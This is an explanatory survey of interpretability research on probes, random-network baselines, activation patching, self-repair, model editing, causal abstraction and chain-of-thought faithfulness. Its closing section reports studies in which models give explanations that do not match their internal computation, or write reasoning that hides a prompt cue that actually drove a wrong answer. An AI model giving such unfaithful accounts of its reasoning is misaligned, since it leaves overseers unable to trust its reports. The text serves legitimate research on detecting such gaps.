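Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions. In one case, the network gave a film review only a 1% chance of being positive, and its attention was mostly on the word "waste". They found another set of attention weights that focused on "was" instead and left the prediction at 1%. They point out that the two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction.

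They also compared attention with gradients. On a large collection of film reviews, their correlations imply that the two measures ranked a pair of words in the same order just over two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. When the task was to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, agreement was close to chance. Agreement was much higher in a simpler network that processes each word separately, at about 83% on the film reviews.

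That difference suggests an explanation. In a BiLSTM, the vector for each word already includes information about the words around it, so the vectors for "waste" and "was" may contain similar information. If each would give a final score of −4.6 by itself (a probability of 1%), then any split of attention between them gives the same score. For example, a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.9 × (−4.6) + 0.1 × (−4.6) = −4.6.

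Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce such weights by itself. Jain and Wallace also assume that only one explanation can be valid, so that finding a second discredits the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest other tests of whether attention weights are meaningful, including one that uses a simple separate network. Attention weights remain possible evidence about a model's reasons, but researchers have to check them in each case.

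### Controls for probes

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. They prefer this to earlier researchers' comparison of probes to thermometers.

To measure the probe's own contribution, researchers give it a second, meaningless task. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, this control task assigns each distinct word a random label, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appears. A probe can only do well at this by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity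 of 35 points.

Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task with random labels, can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored about 94% on the real task and 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. It therefore questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels, and that any success on the control task must be due to the probe itself.

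Controls work best when they target a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

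None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information a probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how much this affected its ability to predict words. They found that how well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered for the task. Even if two properties are equally easy to detect, removing one might ruin the predictions while removing the other changes nothing.

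### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, and some gave a positive result by chance. Among 200 comparisons with no real effect, about ten will pass the usual 5% threshold.

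*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports an experiment on a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, many of its activation patterns correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe detected sentiment better than chance.

As Méloux and colleagues say, a standard statistical correction would probably remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A BERT with random weights still gives every occurrence of "terrible" the same starting vector, so its activations depend on which words a review contains. The probe can recognise sentiment by learning which words are common in bad reviews, even though the network does not.

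Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error, where the result is partly due to chance, as with the salmon.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. A single direction, for instance, cannot describe days of the week that a model arranges in a circle.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
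- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when a researcher measures how easily a probe can detect sentiment and claims that the model computes it.

They consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, and one that also affects methods based on interventions. For the mismatch, they recommend comparing every result with the results from randomised networks. If *B* is the number of random networks, and *k* of them score at least as high as the trained one, the chance of seeing such a result when training made no difference is at most about

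p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough for a significant result if none of them matches the trained one.

Méloux and colleagues compared three kinds of probe on trained models with the same probes on randomised ones. In a trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for grammatical categories passed the test only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. For this comparison, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers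 reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they do add some information about location.

BERT may still have information about sentiment despite these results, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and the gap between trained and random networks widened in the later layers. The comparison with random networks discounts information that was in the words from the start. What it tests depends on which parts are randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained word vectors tests what the later layers contribute.

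Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these faults so far, including amnesic probing, random baselines and limits on how much a probe can learn, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. They are responding to the objection that the faults lie in particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from their criticism.

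### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder and tried to use the labels to recognise where the features were active.

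In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. The scores differed more in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had also found clear differences between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. This fits the explanation for the random BERT, since a network that receives a consistent vector for each word can pass on a lot of structure that it hasn't learned.

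A random layer can preserve this structure. If the input is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find them in either the layer's input or its output. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks could even make their inputs look sparser.

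Features from trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores didn't reflect. In random networks, features tended to be active on one token or a few. In trained networks, they were active on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this range with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for a feature spread evenly over eight.

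The paper argues that a high average score is insufficient evidence that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. It does not claim that they find nothing more. Its experiments covered one family of models and used one model to write the labels. It also cites earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

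### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusals | What a positive answer supports |
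|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? | Researchers can predict refusals from these activations |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Would different activations have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this prompt |

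Evidence that a feature predicts a model's behavior doesn't show that the feature causes it. Suppose an early layer detects the word "bomb", and this both triggers a refusal and leaves a trace in a later layer. The trace would predict refusals very well, but erasing it would not prevent them.

Going from the second level to the third is hard because an average effect doesn't show what a change did to any particular prompt. If adding a direction to the activations raises the number of refusals from 20 to 60 out of 100 prompts, it may have turned 40 answers into refusals. Or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 of the original refusals into answers. Doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but researchers who study networks can rerun a prompt exactly, with and without a change. However, they only learn the effects of the changes they try.

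By this standard, many common claims go beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues put the training of a sparse autoencoder at the first level, because it finds a compact way to describe the activations but doesn't show that this description is the only one. Automatic labels are also at the first level, because a label can predict when a feature is active without establishing what the feature does. Removing a circuit and seeing the behaviour change is evidence at the second level, but only for the prompts and the kind of removal that the researchers used. The claim that this circuit is what carries out the behaviour needs more evidence.

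Better data can close some of these gaps. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no analysis of those texts can separate them, just as no analysis of the first set of film reviews could separate sentiment from exclamation marks. Joshi and colleagues recommend methods that state which factors must vary independently for a concept to be recoverable, so that researchers can check whether they do in their data.

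### When a correlation is enough

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without identifying causes. It proposes that researchers also judge explanations by whether they predict what a model will do with new kinds of input.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every training example fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `))`, so a model could reach perfect accuracy with either. The rules give different answers for `())(`, which has two of each parenthesis but more closing than opening ones after the third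 symbol. The researchers kept such strings out of the training data, then used them to see which rule each model had learned.

The researchers used the models' attention on ordinary strings to try to predict whether they would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. In some models, an attention head consistently distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This held within both the two-layer and the three-layer models. The attention patterns improved the predictions even when the researchers already knew a model's size and training settings. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other models would turn English statements into questions.

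Li and colleagues then tested whether the patterns caused the behaviour by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that always attended to the offending positions became worse at applying the nesting rule, while models with heads whose preference depended on how the string ended became better at it. The two types of head were equally good signs of the nesting rule, even though the second type interfered with it. In the models that formed questions, removing the predictive pattern made almost no difference.

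A feature of a model's internals can reliably predict the model's behaviour without helping to produce it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair with differences in how people respond to painkillers. The punctuation probe would fail their test because its accuracy drops sharply when the texts change. A correlation that passes such a test may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a model will misbehave. It is less useful to someone who wants to repair the model, because they might remove the wrong part.

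The method also needs many models whose behaviour researchers can check, so they can learn which patterns go with which rule. Training hundreds of versions of a commercial model would be too expensive. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models.

Their experiment also shows that interventions can give misleading results. Forcing the heads to spread their attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the new strings. A researcher who had tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

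## Do interventions settle what caused an output?

An intervention can show that part of a network affects an output, which a probe can't do by itself. The standard technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Researchers can measure the effect of this replacement exactly, but they usually want to conclude more from it, such as where the model stores a fact or which mechanism produced an answer.

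### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes this prompt while a program saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in", and answers "Rome".
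3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the program replaces one component's output with the output it saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that one output was enough to change the answer. To measure partial effects, researchers take the model's score for "Paris" before the softmax step, subtract its score for "Rome", and compare this difference across the three runs:

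recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference for "Paris". Repeating the patched run for every component shows which ones matter.

Each number on the map is a fact about the network, so anyone who repeats the runs on the same model should get the same number, whatever they think the component does. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an effect of this kind has a single correct value, but a large effect doesn't prove that the component contains the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues add that changing a model's activations so that it refuses more often in tests may not work against new ways of tricking it.

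### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to investigate where GPT-2 XL stores facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", rather than naming a different landmark, so that the model could no longer identify the subject.

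Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of feedforward and attention blocks separately. At the last token of the subject, the feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They proposed that feedforward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

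Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, they also found a clear peak in the feedforward blocks, around layer 16. When they swapped one subject for another instead, the peak no longer stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they patched at once.

They recommend swapping, though they don't claim that the results with noise are false, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Their reason is that noise can put a network into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. They saw signs of this in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". One attention head in the first layer detects that "John" has occurred twice, which earlier research had shown to be helpful. In the experiments with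 noise, the same head seemed to do harm, and the noise had largely destroyed its usual attention pattern.

How researchers measure the output also matters. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 1%, and patching a component that works against "Paris" lowers this to 0.2%. That drop of 0.8 percentage points looks negligible. But if the probability of "Rome" stays the same, the difference between the two words' scores falls by about 1.6 (the natural logarithm of 5), which is easy to see. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using the difference in scores.

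Even by that measure, patching one head at a time found only one of the three heads known to copy the right name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit also takes extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching.

### If either component is enough

Suppose two components of a model each supply "Paris", and either is enough to produce the answer, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Removing one component changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant, although the model would no longer answer "Paris" if both were removed.

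By contrast, patching the clean activations of either component into the Colosseum prompt restores "Paris", so each component gets a recovery score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice the total effect. If producing "Paris" requires both A and B, the results are reversed.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | None | Full |
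| Both are necessary | Full | None |

A zero effect in one of these tests therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant. Using both tests would distinguish the two cases in the table, but real networks also change what they do when a component is removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the final score of the model's answer, and the drop in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts. They expected the drop to be larger than the direct effect, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt any later layers that use it. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

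The difference came from later layers that compensated for the loss. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feedforward layers that normally lower the answer's score also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

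The name refers to the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off, but McGrath and colleagues note that the compensation is only partial on average.

### How a network repairs itself

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in ordinary text and removed individual attention heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model makes up for when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

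Researchers have found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed attention head, in models of various families and sizes. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved its prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation results by adding back a fixed percentage.

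Some of the repair doesn't involve a backup component at all. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head that contributes to the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. If *r* is the old size divided by the new one, and the head's replacement contributes nothing, the change in the score is

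(*r* − 1) × original score − *r* × head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *r* is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, whereas simple subtraction predicts −0.5. The rescaling has offset more than a third of the loss, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Researchers often ignore it or treat it as linear.

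Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write to the stream. When a head is missing, they have less to cancel. Different neurons do this on different prompts.

It is unclear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda discuss the speculative idea that each layer improves a running prediction. If so, later layers would correct an error regardless of its cause. Whatever the reason for self-repair, ablating a head shows how the model behaves without it, and the resulting change in output can differ considerably from what the head contributed when it was present.

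### Patching a direction instead of a unit

Because a feature can involve many neurons, researchers often patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest unchanged. This can make the network use a path it doesn't normally use.

Suppose a network's output is the activation of unit 3 plus twice the activation of unit 2. Unit 1 responds to the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0 on normal inputs. A researcher patches the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The clean activations of these two units, (1, 0), have a component of 0.707 along this direction. The patch gives the corrupted activations the same component, which changes them from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

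| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units 1 and 2 fully patched | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the direction patched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the clean run, unit 3 alone determines the output, but the patch still has a recovery of 1, which wrongly suggests that the direction carries the information behind the output. The patch took information from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and used it to switch on unit 2, which the network doesn't otherwise use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described this kind of failure, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts among the field's interpretability illusions. In this example, fully patching units 1 and 2 has no effect, which exposes the mistake.

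Researchers can't avoid the problem by patching only whole neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network in which earlier work had found no group of neurons that matched the steps of a simple algorithm. The steps became visible only after researchers rotated the activation space, so that each new axis combined several neurons. A direction that mixes neurons may therefore be either an illusion or the way the network stores a variable.

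### Does an edit show where a fact was?

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. Meng and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their account of GPT-2 XL this way. They treated one weight matrix of a feedforward block, W, as a lookup table. The activations for a subject such as "Space Needle" form a key, k, and multiplying k by W produces a vector with information about the subject.

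To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a vector v that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

ROME chooses the vector u so that uᵀk = 1. The new matrix therefore turns k into Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For any other key, q, the result changes by (v − Wk) times uᵀq, which is small if uᵀq is close to zero. ROME calculates u using a sample of Wikipedia text, to disturb the model's other associations as little as possible.

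On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary retraining of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so this result is weak evidence of where the fact had been stored. A harder test gave better evidence, because ROME's edits carried over to other wordings without changing answers about other subjects, while the competing methods did well on one of these measures but worse on the other.

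An edit that works in one layer is evidence that the fact was stored in that layer only if the same edit fails in other layers. Meng and colleagues themselves suggest that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If they are right, an edit could succeed in a layer that never held the original fact, by changing information from another layer as it passes through. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact predicts where editing works and found that it does not.

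*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also questions whether ROME edits facts at all. One edit changed the model's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome. If the model had learned a new fact, the change should also appear when a prompt reverses the relation or replaces a word with a synonym. ROME did much worse on these tests than on the edited statement, both in GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The paper concludes that ROME changes an association between particular words. It also reports that many factual prompts don't show the pattern that Meng and colleagues found on average.

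### Several explanations that all fit

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how an explanation can fail to be identifiable even in a tiny network whose workings are fully known. The network's input is 0 or 1, two units called A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

The usual test of a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. A and B each pass alone, and they also pass together. Choosing the smallest circuit that passes rules out the pair, even though only the pair describes the network completely, and leaves A and B tied. Any other measure of simplicity that treats A and B alike also leaves them tied, because swapping them doesn't change the network.

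Forcing one component to take a particular value does settle the question:

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the network in every column. This supports testing candidate circuits under more varied interventions as one way to address the problem. When one of the candidates is exactly right, an extra test can only eliminate its rivals. But the researcher here knew which two components to force. In a large network, a backup path may work only for certain prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

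The problem also arises outside examples designed to show it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many explanations that contradicted one another but fitted equally well, including for networks with random weights. Many circuits remained even when the researchers required each one to be faithful and as small as possible.

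*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits the evidence, such as "either path is enough", instead of picking one. It treats explanations as useful summaries, to be judged by how well they support prediction and control. This may not satisfy someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm, but they would need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

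### Matching a network to an algorithm

Another approach starts with a possible algorithm and tests whether the network follows it. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects and has to classify the pairs as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

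To test this, researchers choose the activations they think hold the result for the second pair. They run the network on an input in which the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". Then they take the chosen activations from a run in which the second pair does match and patch them into the first run. Under the algorithm, the answer should now be "yes", because both results are "match".

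An interchange intervention sets part of a network to the value it would have had for a different input. Researchers often report the share of these tests in which the network does what a proposed algorithm predicts. If the two agree under all the relevant interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but gets the effects of interventions right.

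Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on how researchers are allowed to translate its activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, with no limit on the translation, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The main assumptions, as Geiger and colleagues describe them, are that the network gives the right answers, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complex translation can compute any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never computes it.

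A small circuit shows how this can happen. It computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair by itself. But anyone who has the circuit's two results can work out whether the second pair matches:

| First pair matches? | Final answer | Second pair must |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Match |
| Yes | No | Differ |
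| No | Yes | Differ |
| No | No | Match |

Using a translation, a researcher can therefore find a variable for the second pair in this circuit, and the three-step algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the circuit. But intervening on the algorithm's variables is awkward, because changing the result for the first pair requires replacing the rule that computes the final answer, rather than changing one stored number.

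Networks with random weights don't usually solve any task, so the theorem as Geiger and colleagues describe it doesn't apply to them. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues also proved that existing methods of causal abstraction can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. A perfect match is therefore weak evidence that a network learned an algorithm, unless the translation was simple. In practice, the translations that the theorem guarantees are hard to find. Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning them, even with multi-layered reversible networks.

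### Which translations should count?

The most common reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. This keeps the translation from doing complicated calculations of its own, and researchers limit the power of probes for a similar reason. The restriction is also consistent with the findings so far, since Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. But researchers who adopt it will miss any variable that is stored non-linearly, and some neuroscientists think that even arbitrary linear translations are too permissive.

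Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm even if the translation between the two is complicated. Such a translation gives a researcher complete control over the network in principle, because the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every intervention it covers. But they deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

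Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does it by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also manage with arrows that point up or down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, the explanation was too general. The same test works for networks. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found with linear translations helped predict whether models would succeed on new versions of a task. In one task, a model must decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

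This test can reject a translation that fits only the examples used to find it, but it can't guarantee a unique answer, because two different algorithms may make the same predictions for every new input anyone tries.

### Can simplicity make the answer unique?

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, argue that it can under certain conditions. They rely on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest of all those that explain the data. Their theorem concerns the visual concepts behind a collection of images. In their framework, a bicycle depends on a particular arrangement of wheels, a frame and handlebars, so "bicycle" is an effect of its parts. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

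- An image contains enough information to recover all the concepts behind it.
- The probabilities that connect the concepts change smoothly.
- Changes in a higher-level concept affect its parts in sufficiently different ways.
- For each part, there is a group of higher-level concepts that have that part, and only that part, in common.

The last assumption is the minimality condition. Suppose "wheel" contributes to both "bicycle" and "car", and those two concepts share no other part. Together, "bicycle" and "car" then identify "wheel". If "handlebars" contributed only to "bicycle", no combination of concepts would identify it, because every concept with handlebars would also have wheels. Adding a concept such as "jet ski", which has handlebars but no wheels, would solve the problem. Similarly, Kong and colleagues say that a model trained on images in which knights and horses always appear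 together will learn them as one concept.

Suppose a second model produces exactly the same distribution of images and gives each concept no more parts than the true model does. Kong and colleagues prove that each concept in the second model then corresponds to a single true concept, though the concepts may be in a different order and their scales may differ by a reversible change. This guarantee is much stronger than any that a sparse autoencoder provides by itself.

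The proof depends on assumptions that are hard to check for a real model, since nobody has a list of the true concepts or their connections. No trained generator reproduces its data exactly, and Kong and colleagues leave broader departures from the assumptions to future work. When they applied the theory to image generators, they used sparse autoencoders to approximate the required sparsity. Too little sparsity gave dense, unreadable graphs of concepts, while too much left out connections needed to explain the image.

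The theorem also doesn't cover the mechanism by which a language model produces an answer, and the network with two copies of its input shows why extending the theorem to it would be difficult. A and B both affect only the output, so neither has an effect that the other lacks, and they would fail a condition like the one that separates "wheel" from "handlebars". Simplicity can identify parts that have distinctive connections, but self-repair suggests that language models contain many components whose work others can partly take over.

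## Can a model's own account of its reasoning fill the gap?

Users can ask a chat assistant why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply with clear reasons. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these accounts were accurate, much of the work of tracing features and patching activations would be unnecessary.

Some researchers already rely on models' accounts of their own reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers on chains of thought. They estimate that in 217 of them, the main method or a safety claim depends on the written reasoning accurately describing what the model computed. For papers on medical AI, the count was 14 out of 35.

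### An explanation is another output

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict text that people wrote, including their explanations. Later stages mostly reward answers that people like or that are correct. Training doesn't normally compare an explanation with the activations that produced the answer, so a model can learn to write explanations that read better but are no more accurate.

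Some of a model's explanations of its reasoning may still be true. Attention heads can read the vectors at earlier tokens, so some information about how the model reached its answer may be available when it writes the explanation. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the model uses that information.

Barez and colleagues set out what a faithful chain of thought would need, using a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model might write that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. They require that:

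- each step matters, so that changing it could change the answer;
- the answer depends on the steps, and not on something else, such as a hint elsewhere in the prompt;
- the steps include every factor that was critical to the answer;
- the steps follow correct standards of reasoning.

The four requirements that Barez and colleagues set can be met without describing every internal computation. The last requirement is questionable because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strict, although they also call the four jointly necessary.

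### Carrying the one

The best-known example of a model whose explanation doesn't match its internals is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, one path estimates the size of the answer, with features for such things as adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while a parallel path works out that the last digit is 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 89 and 98, the two paths together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

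When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, as children learn to do at school. This method is correct, but it isn't the one the graph shows. Haiku probably learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, while training left it to develop its own way of getting the answer without writing anything down.

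When the researchers suppressed Haiku's features for numbers ending in 6, it answered 98. This result is weaker evidence against carrying than it looks. A model that carried could have given the same answer, because treating the last digits as 9 + 9 also means carrying a one. Making the last-digit path treat the sum as 6 + 1 would distinguish the two methods. Carrying would then give 87, because there would be no one to carry, while the two-path method would give 97, the only number between 89 and 98 that ends in 7. The case against carrying therefore depends more on the graph, which captures only part of what Haiku does.

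*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also describes a method unlike the one taught at school. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, or coil, and appear to add by combining positions on it. Interventions on the models supported this account. On a coil that makes one full turn every ten numbers, each step of one is a rotation of 36 degrees, so adding angles gives the last digit of a sum with no step that corresponds to carrying a one. For example, numbers ending in 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5.

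### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and might be more accurate. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. They add a cue to the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

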